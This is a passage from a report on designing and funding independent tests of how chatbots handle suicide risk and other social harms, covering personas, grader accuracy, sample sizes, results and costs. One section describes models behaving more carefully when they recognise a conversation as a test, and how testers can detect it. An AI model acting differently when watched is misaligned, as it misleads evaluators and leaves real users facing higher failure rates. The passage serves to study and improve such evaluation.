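The VERA-MH team wrote 100 personas, or profiles of invented users. Clinicians set the proportions at 30% high risk, 30% medium, 30% low and 10% none. The team then randomly assigned features such as age, money worries, isolation and past suicidal thoughts. Users at no risk are included so that the evaluation penalises a chatbot that treats every sad message as an emergency.

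A suite cannot cover every situation, since four levels of risk, three degrees of openness, three age groups, five languages and three conversation lengths already make 540 combinations. The mix designers choose affects the average score because some situations are harder than others. In DistressBench, models met 62.8% of the weighted criteria in conversations about self-injury without suicidal intent and 75.1% in those about low self-worth, so a suite with more conversations about self-injury would give the same models lower scores.

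DistressBench, VERA-MH and the audit by Nepal and colleagues are all in English. The VERA-MH team warns that machine translation would not fix this, because people allude to suicide differently across languages and cultures. A United States crisis line is also useless to someone in Kenya. A suite for another country needs clinicians who work there and speak to patients in their own language.

Designers also have to guard against stereotypes. The VERA-MH team left race out of its personas and withheld the personas' names from the model playing the user, fearing that the model would produce a caricature. This precaution is reasonable, but it means the suite cannot test whether a chatbot treats users of different races differently.

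Developers have an advantage in writing test cases because they can see how users describe suicidal thoughts, but independent organisations can build a held-out set that no developer has seen.

### Simulating a conversation

A designer can fix the user's messages in advance or have a language model improvise them. Fixed messages put every chatbot in the same situation. Nepal and colleagues used a branching script in which the user sent another refusal only if the chatbot's previous reply still contained a referral. DistressBench's messages never change, and nearly all of its longer conversations have exactly three user messages, which is too few to show what happens when somebody grows more desperate over an hour.

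Improvised users can react, but they may not sound like people. In early versions of VERA-MH, they wrote grammatical messages of several paragraphs, described their state of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, the validation study of VERA-MH, clinicians rated the realism of the users' communication at 2.9 out of 5 on average. Their judgement of how openly each user had talked about suicidal thoughts matched the level the designers had asked for only 36.5% of the time. This is a serious weakness, because users who hint at suicide without saying so are the hardest for a chatbot to detect, and designers need to know that their suite includes them.

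Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) tested the simulated users in *K-Bench*, a suite from the University of Roehampton and the company Kivira Health, by measuring how closely the wording of their messages resembled 50 real conversations with a chatbot. They found substantial overlap. But the studies that the real conversations came from had excluded users at risk, so the comparison provides little evidence of how well the simulation reproduces someone in danger.

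The designers must also decide which replies to score. Rein and colleagues score only the last one, because that is what the user is left with. When they also gave credit for earlier replies, 13.5% more criteria counted as met in the conversations that clinicians had checked. They also tried having clinicians rate the safety of each reply separately, but withdrew this measure because the clinicians agreed hardly more than chance would predict. Independence would not have improved the measure, but publishing the failed attempt gives readers a reason to trust the rest of their work.

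### Choosing and checking the grader

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check an automated grader against human judgement on a representative sample, and warns that automation can lead them to measure whatever is easy to score automatically. A good grader also gives evidence for its verdicts. The grader in *SAFE-Teen* must cite the supporting messages so that a reviewer can look them up, and it is instructed to ignore any commands in the conversation it is grading.

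Researchers usually report agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The VERA-MH validation found 0.77 among clinicians and 0.81 between the clinicians' majority view and the main grader, GPT-4o. For DistressBench, the figures were 0.64 among clinicians and 0.73 between individual clinicians and a panel of three models. A majority vote of three models smooths out errors that a single rater would make, so the higher figures don't necessarily mean that these graders are better judges than clinicians.

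An agreement figure corrected for chance can also mislead when almost every reply gets the same verdict. The clinicians agreed on 92.8% of the DistressBench criteria about disclaimers, yet their corrected agreement was only 0.27. Hardly any reply contained a disclaimer, so two people who almost always said "no" would have agreed nearly as often by chance. The raw percentage is therefore worth publishing too.

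Neither figure says how much the grader distorts the failure rate. That depends on its sensitivity, the share of real failures that it catches, and its specificity, the share of acceptable replies that it correctly passes. Suppose that a model truly fails in 2% of conversations and that the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. It will catch 1.8 failures in every 100 conversations (0.90 × 2) and wrongly fail another 2.9 (0.03 × 98), for a reported rate of 4.7%. More than half of the reported failures are false alarms. A tester who knows both error rates can work backwards:

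true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.0474 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), which is 0.02, or 2%.

The corrected failure rate depends heavily on the estimate of specificity. If the true specificity were 96%, the same reported rate would imply a failure rate of 0.9%, and if it were 98%, the implied failure rate would be 3.1%. To estimate a specificity of 97% to within one percentage point, a tester needs about 1,100 replies that clinicians have judged acceptable, but the VERA-MH validation used 90 conversations.

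A grader that looks accurate in a validation study can also badly overestimate the failure rate when failures are rare. In the VERA-MH study, clinicians gave the worst rating, "high potential for harm", 23.9% of the time, and GPT-4o gave it 21.8% of the time. The published counts imply that GPT-4o missed about 19% of the clinicians' worst ratings and gave the worst rating to about 6% of the replies they had rated better. These errors nearly cancelled out because failures were common in that sample. If only 2% of replies had deserved the worst rating, a grader with the same error rates would have given it to about 7.6%.

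An outsider's grader is as prone to these errors as a developer's. Publishing the clinicians' ratings lets anyone repeat the check, and the VERA-MH and DistressBench teams have both released theirs or plan to. It also matters that the raters are independent of the evaluation's designers as well as the developer. All of the VERA-MH raters worked for Spring Health, and the study acknowledges that their shared training and culture may have raised their agreement. Even so, when two of them disagreed, the most common split was between the best rating and the worst.

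### How many conversations are enough

A chatbot can answer the same message well once and badly the next time, so testers run each case more than once. They also need enough conversations to detect rare failures. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives a p of about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A model with no failures in 300 conversations could therefore still have a failure rate of about 1%. VERA-MH cites OpenAI's estimate that 1.2 million people a week tell ChatGPT about suicidal plans or intent, and 1% of them would be 12,000 people. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 conversations without a failure.

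Repeating a case adds less information than testing a new one because conversations that start from the same case tend to turn out alike. If a tester runs each case m times and the results for the same case have a correlation of ρ, n conversations give about as much information as n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, if a tester runs 100 cases three times each and the correlation is 0.5, the 300 conversations give about as much information as 150 independent ones. Even if none of them failed, the true failure rate could still be 2%.

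Comparing two models takes more conversations still. A common standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of cases for each model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. To tell 2% from 4%, a tester needs about 1,140 cases per model. To tell 10% from 20%, about 200 will do. Running both models on the same cases usually brings these numbers down somewhat.

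The VERA-MH team recommends two conversations for each of its 100 personas, 200 in total. About 20 of these involve a user at no risk. Two hundred conversations are roughly enough to distinguish a model that fails one time in ten from one that fails one time in five, but far too few to choose between two models that seldom fail, which are the models a hospital or school would be comparing.

The arithmetic is the same for a developer and an outsider. An outsider adds some assurance that nobody stopped testing when the results looked good, but a developer could provide much of that assurance by pre-registering the number of conversations.

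### Results by model

DistressBench ran each of 25 models three times on every case. The table shows the best result from each of six developers and the lowest result overall.

| Model | Weighted criteria met | 95% confidence interval | Conversations with every criterion met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 88.4% | 87.5–89.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3.8 Max (Alibaba) | 77.6% | 76.6–78.7% | 4.5% |
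| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 76.4% | 75.3–77.5% | 3.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 71.6% | 70.2–72.9% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 68.9% | 67.6–70.2% | 1.4% |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 59.1% | 57.6–60.5% | 0.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 41.2% | 40.1–42.4% | 0.2% |

Even with 718 cases, Rein and colleagues could distinguish only 11 of the 24 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking, so they grouped the models into 12 bands instead of ranking each one.

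Models were much better at avoiding harm than at helping. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria on harmful content but 46% of those on de-escalation. Even when models fully recognised a crisis, they missed at least one of the clinicians' criteria on resources 35.3% of the time. The team examined 200 of these conversations and found that only 5.5% offered no route to human help. The rest offered one, though it was often generic where the clinician had wanted a specific service or safety step.

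Meta's models got the three highest scores. Meta bought a large minority stake in Scale AI in 2025, and one of the three graders was also a Meta model. Rein and colleagues rescored the replies without that grader and found no sign that it had favoured Meta models, and a panel of three different graders produced the same top five. These checks are good evidence against a biased grader, but they do not test the choice of what to reward. Longer replies tend to meet more criteria, and Muse Spark 1.2's median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model. It fell from first place to seventh after an adjustment for length, though the adjustment may be too harsh because a safety plan takes up space.

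### Revising the suite

The first version of a rubric rarely works. In the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), 15 clinicians rated an early set of conversations and agreed with one another only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the dimension. They rated the chatbot's behaviour as actively damaging in 7% of their ratings, while the automated grader never did. The team then broke the rubric into a sequence of narrow questions and trained the raters more closely. In the later validation study, all three clinicians gave the same rating about 75% of the time. The raters and conversations had also changed, so the new wording may not explain all of the improvement.

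Revising an evaluation suite also makes earlier checks out of date. The validation study tested a version of VERA-MH with ten user profiles and at most 20 turns per conversation. The current version has 100 personas and recommends up to 30 turns. The grader may not agree with clinicians as well on these longer conversations.

Results go out of date when a model changes, so Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and setting the evaluator tested. In DistressBench, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 2.1 points higher than Fable 5, but only because it returned fewer blank replies. On the 668 cases that both versions answered, the newer one scored 2.3 points lower. Nepal and colleagues compared five pairs of older and newer chatbots, and in every pair the newer one stopped recommending help sooner. Results also depend on the setting. Vowels and colleagues compared 61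 set-ups with and without instructions to behave therapeutically, and with the instructions the score for handling risk was higher in 24 and lower in 37.

### Whether the score measures safety

A suite's construct validity is easier to check when readers can compare it with other suites for the same harm. The suicide suites, for example, give different results. Nepal and colleagues found that virtually every chatbot immediately referred the user to outside help. Yet when members of the VERA-MH team ran their suite on ten general-purpose models, none scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding users to human care, according to Rein and colleagues. Both results can be right because the criteria differ. Nepal and colleagues counted any recommendation to contact another person or service, while a top rating in VERA-MH also requires the chatbot to encourage professional care and present crisis resources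 in a digestible way.

Claude Fable 5 has the highest score for handling risk in K-Bench but sits in the ninth of 12 bands in DistressBench. Blank replies explain part of the gap, since without them its DistressBench score would rise from 69.4% to 75.3%. Another likely reason is that K-Bench gives a lot of credit for asking about the user's risk, whereas DistressBench gives more for practical steps in the final reply. Nepal and colleagues saw a similar pattern in four Claude models, which kept asking whether the user was safe but rarely continued to recommend outside help. Long replies also tend to gain points in DistressBench, but VERA-MH's rubric penalises an overwhelming list of resources. A developer could quote whichever suite gave its model the better result, and a buyer who saw only the words "suicide safety" would not know what the model had done well.

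A score should also agree with experts' judgement of the reply as a whole. The evidence of such agreement from DistressBench is weak. Replies that a clinician was willing to send met 66.5% of the criteria, compared with 58.2% for replies the clinician would not send. The clinicians hardly agreed with one another about which replies to send, so this small difference is uncertain. Rein and colleagues therefore describe the score as a measure of criteria met, not of care delivered.

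The hardest step is from a good reply to a person who comes to less harm. A referral helps only if someone acts on it, and Nepal and colleagues point to research in which programmes to encourage help-seeking improved people's attitudes but not, on average, their behaviour. A chatbot could therefore score perfectly on referrals and change very little. Several kinds of evidence could show whether scores mean anything for real users:

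- **Audits of real conversations.** In *Beyond simulations* (2026), Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, from the company Slingshot AI and two universities, reran four published sets of safety tests and then examined more than 20,000 real conversations with an AI built for mental health support. Such an audit can show whether the failures in a test also occur in use, but it requires data that outsiders seldom have.
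- **User studies.** People who have recovered from a crisis could talk to different chatbots, with a clinician present, and say which replies would have made them more or less likely to seek help.
- **Incident records.** If a suite works, models with worse scores should be involved in more incidents for the same number of vulnerable users. Researchers would need usage figures to make that comparison, and they would miss every incident that nobody reported.
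- **Randomised trials.** Researchers could assign users to one of two versions of a chatbot, both of which clinicians consider acceptable, and record how many go on to contact a crisis line, a doctor or a friend.

A trial that counted suicide attempts would have to be very large. If 0.5% of users made an attempt during the study and a better chatbot cut that to 0.4%, the formula for comparing two models gives about 70,000 people in each group. Contact with a crisis line is a more practical outcome to measure, but researchers would still have to show that it leads to fewer attempts. This evidence would improve a suite whoever collected it. The main advantage of independence is that embarrassing results are more likely to be published.

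### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Training can cause this unintentionally. If a developer trains a model on thousands of invented crisis conversations and rewards careful replies, the model may learn to be careful mainly when a conversation resembles those examples. The reasoning that some models write before they answer has sometimes included remarks that a situation looks like an evaluation.

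Evaluation suites about suicide contain many clues that the conversations are tests. Simulated users repeat themselves, and in the audit by Nepal and colleagues, a user discloses suicidal thoughts and then sends ten prepared lines about medieval history, whatever the chatbot says. Suppose that a model gives a harmful reply in 1% of the conversations that it recognises as tests and in 6% of all others. If it recognises half of the test conversations, the measured failure rate will be 3.5%, while real users face a rate of 6%. The actual size of this effect in conversations about suicide is still unknown.

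A tester can check whether a model behaves differently when a case looks simulated by running each case in two forms, one with the usual signs of a simulation and one rewritten by people with experience of a crisis in their own words. If the model fails more often on the rewritten cases, the original score was probably too good. The tester can also ask the model to sort real transcripts from simulated ones. If it does no better than chance, it is unlikely to be adjusting its behaviour to simulations, although a model that can tell them apart may still respond to both in the same way.

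Outsiders who test the consumer app have a small advantage here, because their messages arrive among millions of ordinary ones. Developers have a greater advantage because, with suitable privacy protection, they can apply the suite's rubric to a sample of real conversations in which users were at similar risk, and compare the failure rate with the suite's. A large difference would suggest that the suite is misleading, either because the model recognised the test or because the cases were too unlike real life.

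## The people, money and upkeep an evaluation suite needs

Clinicians' time, repeated conversations and secret test cases all cost money, so an independent organisation's budget limits which harms it can test for and how well.

### What existing suites took to build

OpenAI launched HealthBench in May 2025 to measure how well chatbots handle health questions. Its criteria include accuracy and whether the answer sends people to a doctor when necessary, so it catches some harmful answers, though it isn't purely a test of harm. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), it has 5,000 conversations, each with its own physician-written rubric. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries took part, and that the cases cover 26 specialties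 and 49 languages. *ClinConsensus* (2026) puts the number of scoring criteria at 48,562, or about 185 for each doctor. At five minutes per criterion, the criteria alone would have taken about 4,000 hours of doctors' time.

Outsiders have since adopted HealthBench. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes its use on another medical assistant, and Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, lists it among its additional evaluations in its methodology, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. But parts of it quickly became too easy. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 32.0% on the full suite and the reasoning version of GPT-5 scored 67.2%. On a subset that at least two physicians had validated, the scores were 88.7% and 95.7%, which leaves little room to distinguish better models. OpenAI has since released a successor, HealthBench Professional. OpenAI says GPT-5.4 outperforms doctors on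 it even when the doctors have unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

The AILuminate benchmark comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit association whose board includes people from universities and from small and large companies. It covers 12 hazards, including self-harm, hate, privacy and unqualified advice about elections. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) reports that MLCommons considered more than 25 suppliers, interviewed six and hired three to write 24,000 English prompts, half of which it keeps secret. Two more companies supplied raters to label sample replies, with three raters for each reply. Volunteers led the eight working groups, and 15 volunteers checked the prompts for realism. Many of the contributors worked for companies such as Google, Meta and NVIDIA, so the industry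 being tested donated some of the labour.

Smaller groups save money by simulating users and reusing other people's work. KORA is an open-source suite on child safety whose makers report no commercial interest in the results. Herlin reports in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* that the models failed nearly half of the scenarios on average. ImpactBench, led by the MIT Media Lab, measures whether chatbots support or undermine people's wellbeing. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues took 809 measures of behaviour from 26 benchmarks and ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models.

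| Suite | Human expertise | Test material | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 262 physicians | 5,000 conversations in 49 languages | Outsiders adopted it; one subset is nearly saturated; OpenAI released a successor |
| AILuminate | Three prompt suppliers, two labelling companies, volunteers | 24,000 single prompts per language | Government institutes reused part of it; MLCommons added French and a draft suite of attacks on safeguards |
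| KORA | Child-safety experts, who helped to define the risks | Simulated conversations on 25 risks | Another group built on its software; KORA added a version for consumer apps |
| ImpactBench | Expert reviewers, who checked the automated grader | 809 measures, 48,540 conversations | The results are on a public platform, which the team intends to expand |

AILuminate has far more cases than HealthBench, but its raters needed less expertise. For medical, legal, financial and electoral questions, they checked only whether a reply gave advice and whether it carried a disclaimer, not whether the advice was true. A chatbot that gave the wrong polling date and told the user to check it would pass. MLCommons recognised a similar weakness in its self-harm category and asked a psychiatric research group at Stanford to look for unacceptable replies that ordinary raters might miss.

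### An illustrative budget

Teams seldom publish what a suite cost them. The budget below is an illustration for one harm in one language. It assumes that an hour of expert time costs $150 and that a conversation, including the simulated user and the automated grader, costs 10 cents.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 500 scenarios | 500 × 1.25 hours = 625 hours | $93,750 |
| Grading 1,000 transcripts to check the automated grader | 1,000 × 3 experts × 10 minutes = 500 hours | $75,000 |
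| Running 12 models 10 times on each scenario | 12 × 10 × 500 = 60,000 conversations | $6,000 |
| Total | | $174,750 |

Expert time accounts for about 97% of this total. The full cost would be higher, because the budget leaves out the engineers, the project manager and the training of the graders. The project is affordable only because grading is automated. If three experts graded all 60,000 conversations, the work would take 30,000 hours and cost $4.5 million.

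Running the models would cost as much as the experts only if the price of a conversation rose to $2.81 ($168,750 ÷ 60,000). Long conversations raise the price because a chatbot normally processes everything said so far before each reply. If every exchange is the same length, a conversation with three exchanges involves 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 units of processing, while one with 20 involves 210. Discounts for text the model has already processed reduce the difference in price.

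Runs can easily become the largest expense when testing agents, which browse websites or carry out other long tasks on a user's behalf. At $10 a run, 60,000 runs would cost $600,000, or 78% of the total. The tester should then cut repeat runs of each scenario first. If results for the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, ten runs of each of the 500 scenarios give as much information about a model as 909 independent runs, and two runs of each give as much as 667. Dropping from ten runs to two would therefore keep 73% of the information for a fifth of the running cost. The same cut would save only $4,800 in the chatbot budget.

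Adding a language mostly requires more expert time. If local experts could adapt a scenario in half the time it took to write, and they graded 1,000 transcripts in their own language, each added language would take 812.5 hours and cost about $122,000. A suite in ten languages would then need about $1.27 million of expert time.

These costs help explain why most languages get little or no coverage. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. HealthBench covers 49, but with an average of only about 100 conversations each. The *ClinConsensus* team wrote 75,000 criteria for its Chinese cases alone, more than HealthBench has across all its languages. MLCommons planned AILuminate in English, French, Chinese and Hindi,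 but has public results only for English and French.

Translation is a cheaper option, and the main suppliers of AILuminate's Hindi prompts could use machine translation with human revision. MLCommons also commissioned Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, to make up for the limits of translation. Tattle worked with social workers, psychologists, journalists and researchers to write 2,000 Hindi prompts, half on hate and half on sex-related crimes.

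Even government institutes economised when they ran a joint multilingual test in 2025. They reused part of AILuminate, and *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) reports that they ran the tests only once in each language and had few human reviewers for some languages.

### The supply of experts

More money does not immediately produce more people who can write good tests. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that writing the hardest test cases requires a combination of professional knowledge, judgement that nobody can reduce to rules, familiarity with how AI systems fail, and skill in designing tests. They think that only about 1% of practitioners in a field have this combination, and that hiring many less expert people cannot make up for a lack of them because those people would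 mostly write easy cases.

Their evidence comes from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI systems. In the data, more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance earned an average of 15–25% more per hour on the platform than in their main jobs. Those in the top quarter for task difficulty and scarce credentials earned 35–50% more. If the $150 in the illustrative budget were an expert's ordinary hourly pay, a premium of 35–50% would raise the cost of expert time from about $169,000 to about $228,000–$253,000.

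The premium supports the view that difficult evaluation work is scarce, but the figure comes from a single company that profits from selling such work. The data also leave out crisis counsellors, social workers and people who have experienced the harm. For instance, an evaluation of how a chatbot treats disabled users may depend less on an elite specialist than on disabled people with the time and support to take part. Kalkar and colleagues recommend including them in both attacks on the system and trials in homes and workplaces.

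Independent evaluators compete with developers for the same specialists. OpenAI recruited 262 physicians for HealthBench and more than 170 clinicians for its work on sensitive conversations. A developer can treat the cost of recruiting specialists as part of the cost of its product, whereas a charity has to raise the money first. Kalkar and colleagues add that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. People in that pool often share professional networks and ideas about which risks matter, so an independent organisation that hires from it may gain technical skill but still overlook the same harms.

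Kalkar and colleagues want public investment in training, a professional certificate that evaluators would have to renew, and tests of their competence. Some of these tests would be hidden among ordinary assignments so evaluators could not prepare for them. No institution yet certifies AI evaluators this way. Certification could make results more trustworthy, but expensive certification would also keep out the community groups whose knowledge the current pool of evaluators lacks.

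### Keeping a suite useful

Esposito and Zhang describe a benchmark as something that wears out. In their model, the power of a test case to distinguish between AI systems is

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the difficulty of the case, c is the capability of the best models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far developers or models have learned to anticipate the case. The function φ is highest when difficulty and capability are equal. A case therefore loses value if every model passes it or every model fails it, and also if it leaks into training data. As models improve, the useful cases are the hard ones, which take the scarcest experts to write.

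This approach suits tests of capability better than tests of harm. If all current chatbots pass a case about suicide, the case can no longer rank them, but it can still show that a new version has got worse. In every pair of chatbots that Nepal and colleagues compared, for example, the newer one stopped recommending help sooner. Old cases are therefore worth keeping, especially as they are cheap to run. In the illustrative budget, testing one new model takes 5,000 conversations and costs $500.

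Keeping the test itself valid costs much more. Suppose the organisation replaces 30% of its scenarios each year, because they have become too easy or too well known, and has experts grade another 1,000 transcripts to check that the automated grader still works on the newest models. That takes 687.5 hours, or about $103,000 a year, which is 61% of the original bill for expert time. If a grant covered only the first version, the suite would soon be out of date.

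MLCommons planned for some of this wear. It commissioned reserve prompts that it can rotate into the secret set, and it requires companies to label results from retired versions as obsolete. It also grades most models against a reference based on the two best-scoring small open models. A model with fewer than half as many violations as the reference is "Very Good", and one with at least three times as many is "Poor". As small models improve, the standard rises without anyone rewriting the scale, but an unchanged chatbot can drop a grade. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed threshold, set at violations in 0.1% of replies.

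Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models received "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate, but that every model tested became less safe when users deliberately attacked its safeguards. The suite can therefore still find failures. However, it still sends only one message per conversation, although Ghosh and colleagues had identified the lack of longer conversations as a gap in the first version. Adding longer conversations would require new cases and probably a new grader, so the work would be closer to building a second suite than to updating the existing one.

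### Designing a test without controlling the means to run it

An organisation can have good experts and still depend on others for computing power, data or access to a model. Adan and colleagues developed a framework called PAAI (power, access, adequacy, independence) to trace this dependence. Power is authority over the design (who decides what counts as harm and how to score it) and over the infrastructure (who controls the computers, data, funding and models). Access is the terms on which an evaluator can use these resources and for how long. Adequacy is whether the resources are good enough for the purpose and whether the test fits local conditions. Independence is whether the evaluator can choose what to test, run and repeat the tests, and publish without a provider's approval.

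Adan and colleagues applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Three researchers coded each project separately before agreeing on a result. Six of the projects show the range.

| Project | Design | Resources | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya's AI Safety Institute, joint test of agents | Shared with foreign institutes | Lead institutes ran Kenya's tasks | Minimal |
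| Uhura, on truthfulness and science questions | African-led | Free credits from OpenAI | Partial |
| IrokoBench, on African languages | African-led | Five short-term sources | Partial |
| InkubaLM, a language model and its tests | African-led | Free Microsoft cloud credits | Partial |
| Sunbird AI, on speech recognition | African-led | Grant | High, limited by cost |
| SAfriSenti, on detecting sentiment | African-led | Own hardware and some rented computing | High, limited by reliance on volunteers |

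African teams were only partly independent when they designed the evaluation but outsiders controlled the infrastructure. A provider could let credits expire before the team had tested the next model, or a team might hesitate to publish harsh findings about a company whose credits it hoped to renew. Adan and colleagues do not document such self-censorship in these projects.

The classification also depends on how the study treats grants. It counts grant money as under the evaluator's control, because a provider cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period, but counts free credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. That distinction is reasonable for a single study, but it is less informative about the future, since grants also end and all twelve projects relied on temporary resources. Only three of the twelve were safety tests, so the evidence applies to harm evaluations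 mostly by analogy.

Some of the studies needed little hardware. Sunbird's used about 20 hours of processing on high-end chips, and the SAfriSenti team had no outside funding. Another of the twelve, a Spanish-led study of fetal ultrasound, used a single consumer graphics card for its analysis. Clinicians and researchers in five African countries collected the scans, but African institutions neither designed the evaluation nor did the analysis, and cheaper computing would not have changed that. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test lead at least one part of it, including the scoring, and have direct access to the models.

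### Choosing what to test with little money

A small organisation cannot cover every harm, so it has to decide which results would be worth the expense. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from INESIA, the French government's institute for AI evaluation. INESIA recommends that evaluators first identify the decision their work will inform, who will make it, and what results would change it. It then advises them to run light tests to see whether there is a problem worth examining in depth, and to state the limitations in their report.

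For example, a children's charity might have to advise schools on whether to allow a particular chatbot. A ranking of 12 models would not help much if the schools were considering only one. The charity could write 60 scenarios, run each once and have an expert read the replies. At the rates in the illustrative budget, that would take 85 hours and cost about $12,750. If the chatbot failed in 5% of such conversations, the charity would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure and could then decide whether to pay for a larger study.

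A light test is much less useful for rare harms. If the failure rate were 1%, the same pilot would have only a 45% chance of finding a failure, so a clean result could be falsely reassuring. The charity should not drop a subject as serious as encouraging suicide just because a small pilot found nothing. It could look for warning signs in complaints and incident reports, or concentrate its scenarios on the situations experts consider most dangerous.

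The charity should also check whether a suitable test already exists. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. The paper's own comparison of 24 models reused five existing benchmarks. An organisation with little money may achieve more by running a neglected test on current products than by publishing a new one.

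### Sharing the cost

Shared software saves each group from building its own system for simulating users and recording results. MLCommons publishes the code that runs AILuminate, and KORA lets other groups adapt its tool. The suite in apgard ai's *Introducing the apgard Benchmark for Youth Mental Wellbeing* tests how chatbots respond to teenagers who ask, for instance, how to hide self-harm marks before a gym class. It runs on KORA's software, so its makers could spend their grant on the subject they know. But shared software also spreads mistakes. If several suites use the same faulty grader, their agreement is little evidence that their results are correct.

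Reusing test cases avoids the largest expense in the illustrative budget, but the new purpose has to match the old one. ImpactBench achieved its breadth by converting existing benchmarks to a common format. Its 48,540 conversations average only six per measure for each model. Six conversations without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 39%, so the suite is more useful for finding broad patterns than for ruling out any particular harm in a model. Groups that publish their cases still need a held-out set, which a trusted body could keep and run for several organisations.

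A smaller suite can also be cheaper to run. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* presents a method for examining which abilities each question in a benchmark measures, so that designers can build smaller, more focused tests. This would save little on short chatbot conversations, but it could save a lot on agent runs that cost $10 each. Designers of harm tests would have to be careful not to remove a case merely because most models pass it.

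Esposito and Zhang see a case for public funding because whoever pays for a good benchmark receives only part of its value. Suppose a suite helps schools, parents and regulators avoid $1 million of harm, but its maker can earn only 10% of that by selling reports. If the suite cost $174,750, the maker would lose money, even though society would gain more than $800,000. Developers can justify the expense more easily because they also use the results to improve their products, but they have less reason to pay for tests that would embarrass them.

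Charities are starting to fill some of the gap. *A benchmark for AI to build trust* announces a public suite from Full Fact, the British fact-checking organisation. Common Sense Media (2026) has launched a Youth AI Safety Institute to build open-source evaluations and publish results. Duffy's *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools* reports that the institute has backing from the industry. This backing creates a conflict of interest that the institute will have to manage.

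Adan and colleagues argue that public money should support lasting institutions instead of separate projects. They found no African project that combined its own computers, a permanent team and a multi-year mandate to assess AI systems in use on the continent. Kenya's AI Safety Institute came closest, with a permanent team and a long-term mandate but no documented computers of its own.

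## What outsiders can and cannot see

Anyone can type a question into a chatbot, but few outside testers, even well-funded ones, can switch off the chatbot's filters, read the developer's unpublished test results or find out how many users asked the same question last week.

### Levels of access

Five kinds of access matter for social harms.

| What the tester can reach | Questions it can answer | What stays hidden |
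|---|---|---|
| Consumer product | What does a voter or a person in crisis receive, including any links and warnings? | Why the system replied as it did, and often which version was running |
| API | How often does the model fail across thousands of controlled questions? | Safeguards that exist only in the app |
| Model without safeguards | How much of the safety comes from the model, and how much from the filters around it? | How people use the product |
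| Internal documents and staff | Which harms did the developer test for, and what did it leave out of the system card? | What happens to users after release |
| Usage records | How often do users raise the subject, and how often does the model fail them? | Whether a user later came to harm |

More access of one kind doesn't make up for a lack of another. A researcher who can query the model directly may know less about what voters read on their phones than a volunteer with a free account. Thousands of API conversations could not show whether Anthropic's filter caused the blank replies in DistressBench, but a short test with the filter switched off probably would have.

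Outside testers face a similar problem when a chatbot leaks personal data, such as someone's home address. A tester with an API account can show that this happens and how often. The remedy depends on whether the model memorised the address, looked it up or guessed, and to find that out the tester would need the training data or a log of the chatbot's web searches.

Kalkar and colleagues sort the hidden evidence by who holds it. Developers hold "upstream" information, such as training data, testing protocols, pre-release error rates and safeguard design. The businesses and public bodies that deploy a system hold some of the "downstream" information about what happens when people use it, but often nobody collects this information. An employer that screens applicants with a tool it bought knows whom it rejected but not how the developer trained the model. An evaluator looking for discrimination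 may need evidence from both the employer and the developer.

Official status does not guarantee access either. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency depended on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data from its automated system. When the state's Auditor General asked for data, the agency did not supply credible, complete and timely records, which weakened the audits. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to require developers to share upstream information with whoever evaluates a deployed system.

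### The 2026 voting test

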